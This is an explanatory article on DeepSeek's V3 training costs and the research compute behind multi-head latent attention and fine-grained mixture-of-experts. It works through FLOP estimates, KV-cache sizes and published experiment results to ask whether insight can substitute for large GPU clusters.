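# How much research compute DeepSeek's efficiency innovations took, and whether insight can replace large clusters

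## What the $5.6 million figure covers, and how training compute is counted

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that the hedge fund High-Flyer spun off in May 2023 (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, *DeepSeek Debates*, 2025). It publishes the weights of its models (the trained numbers needed to run them), and by August 2026 it was preparing for a possible stock-market listing (AsiaOne, *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models*, 2026).

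In December 2024, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a large language model that came close to the best American models of the time on standard tests, and put the cost of training it at $5.576 million. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, then lost a record $600 billion of market value in one day, TechSpot reported. Investors seemed to have concluded that good ideas could replace large numbers of chips.

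The $5.576 million is a poor guide to whether they were right, because it covers a single training run. V3 and R1 owe much of their efficiency to four innovations: multi-head latent attention, fine-grained mixture-of-experts, FP8 training and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. DeepSeek had to run experiments to test these, and the figure excludes the compute (the arithmetic its chips performed) for those experiments.

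### The bill for V3

DeepSeek counts its costs in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor in use for one hour. DeepSeek used the H800, a variant of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. The H800 computes as fast as the H100 for this kind of work but exchanges data with other GPUs more slowly. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later hardware paper from DeepSeek, gives the speed of the links inside a server as 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) splits the GPU-hours into three stages and prices them all at $2 an hour.

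| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text, took almost all of the GPU-hours. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens at 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion, which gives the 2.664 million GPU-hours in the table, or 54 days on its cluster of 2,048 H800s. Context extension then raised the longest input the model could handle from 4,000 tokens to 128,000. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, took less than 0.2 percent of the hours.

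The $2 per GPU-hour is an assumed rental price. Patel and colleagues say DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so probably nobody was ever billed $5.576 million. That total is the number of GPU-hours multiplied by the assumed price, so it gives no more information about compute than the hours do.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states directly after the total that the figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment changes or removes one component of a model and keeps the rest fixed, to measure what that component contributes. The table also has no line for building the R1-series model that DeepSeek used to help teach V3 to reason during post-training.

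### Six operations per parameter per token

GPU-hours depend on the chip and on how well the software uses it, so comparisons between experiments need a more neutral unit. That unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. (FLOP/s, with the stroke, is a speed.) A simple rule gives the total for a training run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

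The rule of six operations per parameter per token goes back at least to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and *CWM* (2025) contains a short derivation. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. When the model processes a token in the forward pass, it multiplies an input by each parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about four operations per parameter, twice as many as the forward pass, because it computes one set of gradients for the parameters and another for the inputs.

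The word "active" matters for V3, which is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, and each token passes through only eight of them, plus one that every token shares. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, but 37 billion of them do the work for any one token. So the pre-training run took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Anyone who put in the total parameters by mistake would get a number eighteen times too high.

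The research group Epoch AI did the same multiplication when sceptics accused DeepSeek of hiding costs. It found no evidence of under-reporting, and thought the stated hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design. This shows that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other, but it doesn't quite prove them true, because outsiders can count the parameters in the public weights but can't check how many tokens the model was trained on.

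The rule omits part of the arithmetic in attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. That part grows with the length of the text and doesn't depend on the number of parameters. The omission is modest for V3 at its pre-training length of about 4,000 tokens. The rule gives 222 billion FLOP per token (six times 37 billion active parameters), while Zhao and colleagues put the full figure at about 250 billion. Based on the dimensions DeepSeek published, the omitted arithmetic in V3's 128 attention heads comes to roughly 30 billion, enough to explain the whole gap.

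The rule's omission of attention arithmetic matters a good deal for longer texts. The context-extension stage used 119,000 GPU-hours to process about 126 billion tokens, a count estimated from its published batch sizes. That is five times as many GPU-hours per token as in pre-training, and the extra attention arithmetic accounts for a good part of the difference. Most of the experiments relevant here used short texts, for which the rule is accurate enough.

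### Turning FLOP into hours and dollars

The V3 run also gives a rate for converting GPU-hours to FLOP. It used 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 9.6 billion GPU-seconds, to perform 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about 340 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. Measurements by Zhao and colleagues imply that an H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about 989 trillion FLOP/s, so V3 trained at roughly a third of that peak.

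Zhao and colleagues report 385 trillion FLOP/s, or 39 percent of peak, including the attention arithmetic that the rule omits. Using their 250 billion FLOP per token in the division gives 386 trillion, which matches their figure almost exactly.

The figure of a third of peak overstates how fully V3 used its chips, because V3 did most of its arithmetic in an 8-bit format that in theory runs twice as fast as the format behind that peak. Epoch AI estimated that the run reached 23 percent of the 8-bit peak, but it assumed a slower version of the H800 than the one DeepSeek later described. With the right chip, the share is closer to 17 percent. Mixture-of-experts models such as V3 are hard to train efficiently because their tokens must constantly move between chips.

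At 340 trillion FLOP/s, a GPU performs about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. An experiment of 10²³ FLOP then takes about 81,000 GPU-hours and costs about $160,000 at DeepSeek's price. Although 385 trillion FLOP/s is closer to the chips' actual speed, the lower figure is the right one here because it comes from the same short rule as the experiment's FLOP count. That rule leaves out attention arithmetic in both, so the omissions roughly cancel.

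The conversion probably underestimates the cost of early experiments. The final run benefited from months of tuning, while an early experiment may have used less efficient code or plain 16-bit arithmetic. If it ran at half the speed, it would have cost twice as much.

### Three costs under one name

Much of the disagreement over DeepSeek in early 2025 came from people comparing three different quantities. The first is the cost of the final run, the training run that produced the released model. The second is research compute, which includes all experiments, failed attempts and tests but excludes the final run and serving users. The third is the price of the hardware the company owns, regardless of how the company uses it.

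TechSpot, for example, set the $5.576 million beside a claim that DeepSeek's "true costs" were $1.6 billion. The larger figure is Patel and colleagues' estimate of everything DeepSeek had spent on servers. Servers outlast any one model, and High-Flyer and DeepSeek share theirs for trading, answering users' questions and research. Subtracting one figure from the other therefore doesn't give the research compute.

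Buying just the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would cost far more than renting them for the final run. At $30,000 each, a market price for the H100 at the time, they would cost about $61 million, eleven times the price of that run, which took less than two months.

Patel and colleagues also called the $6 million headline figure wrong, and compared it to quoting one item on a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. The comparison is good, but "wrong" seems too strong. The figure is accurate for what DeepSeek said it measured, and the headlines presented it as covering more than that.

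V3's $5.6 million can be compared with the cost of another model's final training run. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the training cost of his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. That is several times V3's figure, a far smaller gap than the one between $6 million and billions. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls, and outsiders can't check his number, but his distinction between the cost of a final run and a company's total spending holds regardless. He also said the extra chips are used to develop the ideas behind a model, and sometimes to train larger models that aren't ready yet.

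Estimates of how far research compute can exceed the final run rest more on experience than on records. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the research institute Ai2, gave an example in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. His team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on the recipe for one release, Tülu 3, and a table like DeepSeek's would include only one of them. Without figures from inside DeepSeek, Lambert guessed that the pre-training experiments for V3 took two to four times the compute the company reported.

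### Counting the compute behind an idea

Most research compute is never made public, but some can be estimated from papers. A paper that introduces a method usually reports on the models trained to test it. If the paper gives their sizes and token counts, anyone can use the rule of six to estimate their training compute.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) did this for 36 pre-training innovations in V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wanted to know whether governments could slow AI progress by capping compute. For each innovation, he added up the estimated training FLOP of every model in the paper that introduced it, including ablations. The total for the Transformer, the 2017 architecture behind nearly all modern language models, is 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which at V3's speed is about 32 GPU-hours,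 or $65.

He also records the speed of the hardware each team used, since some ideas need many chips for a short time. For example, a new way of splitting a model across processors may give mathematically the same result as the old way. Testing it then takes only a few training steps on a big cluster, rather than a full training run. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of FLOP for reasons like this.

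One example is multi-token prediction, a smaller V3 innovation that trains the model to predict the token after next as well as the next one. DeepSeek tested it at two model sizes, training one model with it and one without at each size.

| Pair of models | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP per model | FLOP per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.4 billion | 1.33 trillion | 1.9 × 10²² | 3.8 × 10²² |
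| Large | 20.9 billion | 540 billion | 6.8 × 10²² | 13.5 × 10²² |

The four runs add up to 1.74 × 10²³ FLOP, which is Barnett's figure. That is about 141,000 GPU-hours, or $280,000, and 5 percent of V3's own pre-training. (It is slightly low, because the models with the new objective trained an extra layer that the parameter counts leave out.)

A sum like this is a lower bound on the compute the researchers used, since papers seldom describe failed experiments. It can also miss later tests of the same idea. For example, V3 uses a new method for balancing the load among its sub-networks. Barnett's catalogue lists 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP for this method, based on the paper that introduced it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes four further runs that test the method at larger sizes, and by the same arithmetic these come to 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 66 times as much. Discovery runs, the small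 ones in which researchers first try an idea, can use a tiny fraction of the compute used by validation runs, which check whether the idea still works near the intended scale.

Barnett cautions that his totals are not a lower bound on the compute an innovation required, because researchers with less compute would have used it more sparingly. Whether insight can replace large clusters depends on how much compute was needed, which is much harder to determine from a paper than how much DeepSeek used.

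DeepSeek could have tested multi-token prediction on only the small pair of models and saved more than three quarters of the FLOP. But on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score rose from 50.0 to 53.3 in the small pair and fell from 67.5 to 66.6 in the large pair. Programming scores improved at both sizes. A team that ran only the small models would have adopted the same method but partly misunderstood its effects. Whether it needed the large models depends on how sure it wanted to be before committing 2.7 million GPU-hours. A team that already knows the method works needs less compute than one still looking for it, because it can skip the approaches that fail.

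## Multi-head latent attention: how it works and what its experiments cost

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) in DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, and used it again in V3. MLA did little to lower V3's $5.576 million training bill, because it saves memory when a model generates text for users. Testing MLA still took research compute, because DeepSeek had to train models to find out whether using less memory made them worse.

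### Why long conversations are expensive

In each layer, a model turns every token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, it multiplies that token's query by the key of each earlier token, number by number, and adds up the products. The sum is a score for how relevant the earlier token is. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values. V3 runs 128 parallel copies of this process, called heads, in each of its 61 layers, and every head has its own queries, keys and values.

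The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the model stores them in a KV cache instead of computing them again. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but the cache grows with every token, and the model has to read all of it to generate the next one.

Reading the cache takes longer than the arithmetic, as figures from *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (Zadouri, Strauss and Dao, 2025) show. A cached number in 16-bit format takes up two bytes, and standard attention uses it for one multiplication and one addition, or one FLOP per byte. An H100 can perform about 295 FLOP in the time it needs to load one byte from its main memory, so most of its computing power sits idle. Serving many users at once doesn't help much, because they can share one reading of the model's parameters but each conversation has its own cache.

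Before MLA, the usual way to shrink the cache was to share keys and values among attention heads. In multi-query attention, all heads use a single set, which makes the cache very small but reduces quality somewhat. Grouped-query attention (GQA) is a compromise in which each group of heads shares one set. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B both use GQA with eight groups.

### Compressing keys and values

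MLA gives every head its own keys and values but stores only a compressed version of them. Let h be the 7,168 numbers that represent a token when it enters the attention part of a layer. With simpler symbols than DeepSeek uses in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the main equations are:

c = D h

kᵢ = Kᵢ c  and  vᵢ = Vᵢ c

r = RoPE(R h)

The first line is the down-projection, in which the matrix D reduces the 7,168 numbers to 512. The result, c, is the latent vector that gives the method its name. The second line is the up-projection, in which the matrices Kᵢ and Vᵢ expand c into a key and a value for head i, each with 128 numbers. The third line computes a separate key for position.

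Without compression, the keys and values of 128 heads would take 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. A vector of 512 numbers can't hold 32,768 independent numbers, so MLA works only if keys and values are highly redundant. Zadouri and colleagues cite earlier measurements that gave some reason to expect this, in which a few directions accounted for almost all the variation in a model's keys. Training also adjusts D together with the rest of the model, so the compression can adapt to what the heads use.

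Rebuilding the keys and values of every earlier token at each step would replace a memory problem with an arithmetic one. A rearrangement avoids this. Head i scores an earlier token by multiplying its query qᵢ by that token's key, and

qᵢ · (Kᵢ c) = (Kᵢᵀ qᵢ) · c

where Kᵢᵀ is the matrix Kᵢ with its rows and columns swapped. The right-hand side needs no key at all. The model transforms the new query once and then compares it directly with every stored c. The same trick works for the values: the model averages the stored latent vectors under the attention weights and applies Vᵢ once, to the average. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention*, describe this procedure as absorbing the up-projection into the query.

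### Why position needs its own key

The scores so far ignore word order. Most current models account for it with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. When the model multiplies a query by a key, the two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance between the tokens.

This rotation prevents the rearrangement. If P is the combined rotation, the score becomes qᵢ · (P Kᵢ c), with P between the query and the matrix Kᵢ. Since P changes with the distance between tokens, no single transformed query works for all the earlier tokens. The model would have to repeat the compute-heavy multiplication by Kᵢ for each of them every time it generated a token.

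DeepSeek's solution was to keep position out of the compressed part. The key r has 64 numbers, comes straight from h and carries the rotation. All 128 heads share it. Each head has a matching rotated query of 64 numbers, sᵢ, and the full score is

(qᵢ · kᵢ + sᵢ · r) / √192

where 192 is the combined length of the two keys, 128 + 64. The first product contains no rotation, so the rearrangement still works there. The second needs no up-projection, so the model can store r as it is.

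(V3 compresses its queries as well, to 1,536 numbers. That saves memory during training and has no effect on the cache.)

### The arithmetic behind 70 kilobytes

For each token, V3 stores 512 + 64 = 576 numbers in each of its 61 layers, at two bytes per number:

576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes

This matches the 70.272 kilobytes that Zhao and colleagues report. They also give figures for the Llama and Qwen models. The last row of the table is a calculation for a version of V3 with ordinary keys and values in all 128 heads.

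| Model | Numbers stored per token and layer | Layers | Cache per token | Cache for 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (MLA) | 576 | 61 | 70 KB | 9 GB |
| Qwen2.5 72B (GQA) | 2,048 | 80 | 328 KB | 42 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B (GQA) | 2,048 | 126 | 516 KB | 66 GB |
| V3 with standard attention | 32,768 | 61 | 3,998 KB | 512 GB |

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 3.35 terabytes a second. At that rate, reading the cache of one full-length conversation would take about 20 milliseconds per generated token for Llama and under 3 milliseconds for V3.

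V3's cache is about seven times smaller than Llama's, but MLA accounts for only part of the difference. The cache is 3.6 times smaller per layer, and Llama has twice as many layers. MLA makes the cache 57 times smaller than standard attention would, though by 2024 few developers of big models would have chosen standard attention.

MLA also does more arithmetic with each byte it reads, because all the heads use the same latent vector as both key and value. By Zadouri and colleagues' formula, V3's 128 heads give about 256 FLOP per byte, close to the 295 at which an H100 is fully busy. In *GLM-5* (2026), engineers at the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University attribute V3's number of heads to the balance between computing speed and memory speed on the H800. They consider the same number a poor choice for other chips, because MLA does more arithmetic than GQA for each generated token.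 MLA's dot products run over 576 numbers, compared with 128 for GQA.

MLA's memory advantage over GQA can reverse when several GPUs share the work, which operators often arrange by giving each GPU some of the attention heads. With GQA, each GPU loads only the keys and values its heads need, while with MLA it must load the whole latent vector, because every head depends on it. Liu and colleagues calculate that when eight GPUs split the heads, each GPU loads the equivalent of 256 numbers per token and layer with eight-group GQA, and 576 with MLA. Operators can avoid this by assigning different conversations to different GPUs, but then each GPU needs its own copy of the attention parameters.

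### The published experiments

Barnett estimates that the published training runs for MLA took 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP, just under 5 percent of V3's pre-training compute. At V3's training speed, that is about 126,000 GPU-hours, or $250,000 at DeepSeek's price per GPU-hour. The cluster that trained V3 could have done the runs in two and a half days.

These runs predate V3's 8-bit training system, so they were probably slower. At half of V3's speed they would have cost about $500,000.

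Only two of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue have a larger compute total than MLA, and both are versions of multi-token prediction. GQA, which addresses the same memory problem, has a total of 1.91 × 10²¹ FLOP, about one-eightieth of MLA's, partly because its inventors started from models already trained with standard attention. MLA changes how a model forms its keys and values, and DeepSeek tested it in its own models.

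Barnett gives only the total compute for MLA, but such a total usually consists of a few matched pairs of training runs, like those for multi-token prediction. One pair as large as the larger of the two multi-token prediction pairs would account for almost nine tenths of the MLA total. So the published evidence for MLA can't include many large runs, and most of the compute very likely went into testing the method at large scale, leaving little for exploring alternatives.

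### Earlier failures and months of work

DeepSeek had done some of the search by January 2024, four months before it released MLA. It had trained a 7-billion-parameter model with multi-query attention, and that model did badly on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU. DeepSeek's first mixture-of-experts model had a similar weakness. It scored 45.0 on MMLU, compared with 48.2 for an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model with five times as many attention parameters. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that performance on these tests rises with the capacity of the attention layers.

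That is a plausible origin for MLA, which shrinks the cache without making the heads share keys and values. If so, a compute total for MLA alone can miss the experiments that led to it, as Barnett acknowledges. Training a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 4 × 10²² FLOP per trillion tokens, so one failed run of that length would add more than a quarter to the MLA total.

Patel and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that MLA took several months to develop and used a whole team's working hours and GPU-hours. They cited no source and didn't say how many GPU-hours it took. The claim probably comes from a July 2024 interview with DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, translated by the newsletter ChinaTalk. Liang said a young researcher had summarised how attention mechanisms evolved and then thought of designing an alternative. DeepSeek formed a team for it and "spent months getting it to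 work".

The claim seems to rest on one remark by Liang, who was in a position to know and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the effort. But months of work are a poor guide to compute, since engineers may spend much of that time writing and debugging code. Spread over three months, the published runs would occupy only 58 H800s. A dedicated team could easily have used several times as many, given that the company trained V3 on 2,048 of these chips soon afterwards. The unpublished experiments therefore probably took more compute than the published ones, though Liang gives no number.

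### Tests by other researchers

Once DeepSeek had published the design, others could test it with far less compute, although the smallest tests are the least informative. In *Latent Multi-Head Attention for Small Language Models*, Mehta, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) trained models of 17 million to 203 million parameters on synthetic children's stories. In a 54-million-parameter model with rotary position embedding, halving the size of the stored vectors raised the prediction error by only 0.3 percent over standard attention. By the rule of six, a run like this takes about 10¹⁸ FLOP, or less than one GPU-hour at V3's speed.

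When Mehta and colleagues compressed the vectors to a sixteenth of their size, the error rose by 19 percent and the model stopped producing coherent text. V3 compresses much more strongly, but the experiment is weak evidence about whether MLA works, because Mehta and colleagues compress each head separately. Each head therefore has only its own few numbers to draw on, whereas every head in DeepSeek's design draws on all 512.

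Zadouri and colleagues tested DeepSeek's version at 1.47 billion parameters. They compared perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. MLA reached 10.25 and GQA 10.20, a tiny difference in GQA's favour. At this size MLA offered no gain in quality, although its smaller cache would still be useful.

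Liu and colleagues trained models with up to 2.9 billion parameters, each on 98.3 billion tokens of educational web text. They adjusted other layers so that the models they compared had the same number of parameters. The table gives the average perplexity over seven text collections, where lower is better, and the average score on seven common-sense reasoning tests.

| Attention design | Perplexity | Reasoning score |
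|---|---|---|
| MLA | 13.727 | 58.75 |
| Standard attention | 13.860 | 57.81 |
| GQA | 14.139 | 57.89 |
| Multi-query attention | 14.306 | 57.55 |

Here MLA did best on both measures, with a perplexity 1 percent below standard attention and 3 percent below GQA. This doesn't establish that MLA's advantage appears between 1.5 and 2.9 billion parameters, because the two studies also differ in other ways. For example, Liu and colleagues rescaled MLA's latent vectors before expanding them and found that this helped it noticeably. When they added a gate to the output of the attention layers, the gap between MLA and GQA shrank to about 1 percent. Choices like these matter about as much as the choice between MLA and GQA. The models also trained on texts of only 2,048 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about quality in the long conversations for which MLA is most useful.

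Both groups were proposing their own attention designs and compared them with MLA, so they had no incentive to exaggerate MLA's performance. Liu and colleagues' best design slightly outperformed MLA and generated long texts 2.8 times as fast.

Each of Liu and colleagues' models took about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1,400 GPU-hours at V3's speed. The four in the table would together cost about $11,000, less than a twentieth of the cost of the published MLA experiments. That is roughly what it costs to check a known design at modest scale. Liu and colleagues took the proportions of the latent vector from V3, so they didn't have to find them. DeepSeek also couldn't have learned from a 2.9-billion-parameter model whether MLA would still work well in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

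Zhipu's engineers found a problem with MLA that tests of this kind could easily miss. They train with Muon, a newer algorithm for updating a model's parameters, and with it MLA did worse than GQA with eight groups, trailing by several points on programming problems and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. The cause was that Muon processed the up-projection matrices for all heads as one block. When the engineers split the matrices by head, MLA roughly caught up. They then used MLA, with fewer and larger heads, in GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters. Its 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens imply about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the compute of V3's pre-training.

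## Fine-grained mixture-of-experts: small trials and large checks

MLA mainly saves memory when a model answers users, while DeepSeek's version of mixture-of-experts (MoE) reduces training compute. Zhao and colleagues compare V3, which needs 250 billion FLOP per token, with dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A dense model with 72 billion parameters needs 394 billion FLOP per token, and one with 405 billion parameters needs 2,448 billion.

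DeepSeek published the design in January 2024, almost a year before V3. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports training runs for models with 2 billion to 145 billion total parameters, so we can separate the compute used to find the idea from the compute used to check it.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

Each layer of a Transformer applies attention and then a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The network multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length.

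An MoE layer has N feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one. A small router picks K of them for each token. If u is the token's vector, Eᵢ is expert i and eᵢ is a vector that the model learns for that expert, the layer computes:

sᵢ = softmaxᵢ(u · eᵢ)

gᵢ = sᵢ if sᵢ is among the K highest scores, otherwise 0

output = u + g₁E₁(u) + g₂E₂(u) + … + g_N E_N(u)

The first line compares the token with every expert and turns the results into scores that add up to one. The second keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so the GPUs can skip those experts. The third adds up the chosen experts' outputs, weighted by their scores. Developers can therefore add parameters by adding experts, with almost no extra arithmetic per token.

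Nobody assigns subjects to the experts. The router and the experts learn together, and any specialisation emerges during training.

### Smaller experts, some of them always on

Earlier MoE models often had only 8 or 16 experts per layer and sent each token to one or two of them. Dai and colleagues thought this wasted capacity, because each expert received such varied text that it had to store unrelated knowledge, and because several experts had to learn the same common knowledge, such as basic grammar.

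DeepSeek's main change was to split each expert into m smaller ones, each with a hidden layer 1/m as wide, and to activate m times as many. In a layer with 16 experts that uses two per token, the router can choose 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 different pairs. If m is 4, it chooses eight experts out of 64, which allows 4,426,165,368 combinations. In total, the experts have the same number of parameters and do the same amount of arithmetic as before.

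The finer layer can also do nearly everything the coarse one could. A feed-forward network gives the same output as the sum of four networks that each handle a quarter of its inner list, so the router could reproduce a large expert by always choosing its four quarters together. It could instead mix quarters from different large experts, which the coarse layer didn't allow.

DeepSeek's other change was to exempt some experts from routing and use them for every token. These shared experts can hold the common knowledge, so the others don't each have to learn it. The output becomes

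output = u + (sum of the shared experts' outputs) + (weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs)

and the router picks fewer experts to keep the arithmetic constant. Dai and colleagues credit a 2022 system, DeepSpeed-MoE, with a prototype of this idea.

Sharing one of 16 experts cuts the router's possible combinations from 120 to 15, yet the model improved on most tests. The number of combinations helps illustrate the added flexibility, but it can't fully explain the gains. V3 uses eight of 256 experts, which would allow about 410 trillion combinations if the router could choose freely.

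### Trials at a few hundred dollars each

Dai and colleagues first trained models with 2 billion total parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They measured loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity, on the Pile, a public text collection. Lower loss is better. Their main comparison was with GShard, an older Google design that sends each token to two large experts. The table also includes Switch, which uses one expert per token.

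| Design | FLOP per 2,048 tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Small dense model | 2.9 trillion | 2.060 |
| Switch | 2.9 trillion | 1.881 |
| GShard | 4.3 trillion | 1.867 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 4.3 trillion | 1.808 |
| GShard with experts 1.5 times as large | 5.8 trillion | 1.808 |
| Dense model with 16 times the feed-forward parameters | 24.6 trillion | 1.806 |

With the same data and the same numbers of total and active parameters, DeepSeekMoE reached a loss of 1.808, compared with 1.867 for GShard. GShard needed about 35 percent more compute to match that loss. Dai and colleagues treat the large dense model, in which all experts are always active, as the upper limit on performance for an MoE model of this size. DeepSeekMoE came within 0.002 of the dense model's loss with about a sixth of the compute.

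The table also gives the price of a trial. A run of 100 billion tokens contains about 49 million stretches of 2,048 tokens, so it took

4.3 trillion × 49 million ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

At V3's training speed, that is about 170 GPU-hours, or $340. A single server with eight H800s could finish it in less than a day. DeepSeek did some of its experiments on older, slower A100 chips, but even if that tripled the price, the run would cost about $1,000.

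These discovery runs are small enough that a team can vary one thing at a time. Dai and colleagues split the experts in two and then in four, and the overall results improved each time. They tried one, two and four shared experts out of 64 and found almost no difference, with losses of 1.808, 1.806 and 1.811. They also trained a model that activated only three routed experts instead of seven, and it still beat GShard.

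In one test that needed no further training, Dai and colleagues switched off the shared expert in a finished model and used one more routed expert instead. The loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, and they conclude that routed experts can't replace the shared one. That seems too strong, because the model had used the shared expert for every token throughout training and would have suffered from losing any part it always relied on. The comparison between models trained with and without a shared expert is better evidence.

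Dai and colleagues describe about 14 runs at this size. Together they used roughly 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, worth $6,400, and nearly a third of that was for the large dense model in the table. Three further models, with 13 to 20 billion parameters in their experts, used about 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At this larger size, DeepSeek's design outperformed the enlarged version of GShard on eight of ten tests, though the two had been about equal at the smaller size.

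Other researchers also found that smaller experts help, up to a point. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024) found in its experiments that splitting experts by a factor of 8 worked best, and that at 16 the routing overhead outweighed the gain. DeepSeek split its experts by 4 in its 16-billion-parameter model, because very small experts run inefficiently on GPUs, and by 8 in its 145-billion-parameter model. The best degree of splitting thus depends partly on model size and hardware, so a small trial can't determine it.

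Small trials also can't measure abilities that small models lack. The best 2-billion-parameter model solved about 5 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and Dai and colleagues didn't report MMLU scores at this size.

### What the larger runs added

Dai and colleagues then trained a model with 16.4 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters on 2 trillion tokens. They compared it with DeepSeek's own dense 7-billion-parameter model, trained on the same data. The MoE model used 40 percent as much compute and did about equally well overall. It was better at recalling facts, scoring 64.8 percent on the question-answering test TriviaQA compared with the dense model's 59.7 percent, but worse on MMLU, as noted in the discussion of MLA.

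DeepSeek then trained a model with 145 billion total parameters on 245 billion tokens. This was a short run for a model of that size, and DeepSeek called it an initial study. For comparison, it trained a GShard model of about the same size and a version of its own design with half as many active experts. It also had results for its dense 67-billion-parameter model after the same number of tokens.

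| Model | Compute relative to dense 67B | Loss | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 67B | 100% | 1.905 | 57.2 | 45.1 |
| GShard 137B | 27.8% | 1.961 | 52.5 | 26.3 |
| DeepSeekMoE 145B | 28.5% | 1.876 | 61.1 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeekMoE 142B, half active | 18.2% | 1.888 | 59.8 | 37.5 |

(The losses are higher than in the small trials because these models use a larger vocabulary, in which each token covers more text and is harder to predict.)

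DeepSeek's design kept its advantage over GShard when total parameters increased seventyfold. Its loss was 4.3 percent lower at the large size and 3.2 percent lower at the small one. On MMLU, GShard scored barely above the 25 percent expected from random guessing, so the small difference in loss went with a large difference in ability. But DeepSeek's design again trailed the dense model on MMLU, by almost six points. The small trials were enough to pick the right architecture but not to reveal this weakness.

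The results also help show how much of V3's low cost came from DeepSeek's own changes. If an MoE model needs 28.5 percent of the compute of an equally good dense one, a dense V3 would have cost about $19 million to pre-train instead of $5.3 million. Most of that saving comes from MoE in general, which other researchers had introduced to language models by 2017. DeepSeek's changes saved about a quarter of the compute relative to GShard in the small trials and at least a third in the large ones, where the half-active model beat GShard with 65 percent of the compute.

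A saving of that size is still valuable. If it held for V3, the older design would have needed at least 35 percent more pre-training compute. The extra compute, about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is roughly ten times what all the published DeepSeekMoE experiments used. DeepSeek has also reused the result, and the models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still combine fine-grained and shared experts.

### Rebuilding the total

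Barnett estimates that the DeepSeekMoE experiments used 1.19 × 10²³ FLOP but does not list the individual runs. We can reconstruct most of the total using the rule of six.

| Run | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Cost at V3's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 2.8 billion | 2 trillion | 3.4 × 10²² | $55,000 |
| DeepSeekMoE 145B | 22.2 billion | 245 billion | 3.3 × 10²² | $53,000 |
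| GShard 137B | 21.6 billion | 245 billion | 3.2 × 10²² | $52,000 |
| DeepSeekMoE 142B, half active | 12.2 billion | 245 billion | 1.8 × 10²² | $29,000 |
| Total | | | 1.16 × 10²³ | $189,000 |

These four validation runs account for 97 percent of Barnett's figure. The remaining 3 × 10²¹ FLOP is close to the estimate for the 14 small runs. Adding the three medium-sized models gives 1.24 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than his total, so he may have left them out or counted some runs differently. Either way, the runs DeepSeek used to compare and choose designs took only a few percent of the compute. The 16-billion-parameter run took about 160 times as much as one small trial.

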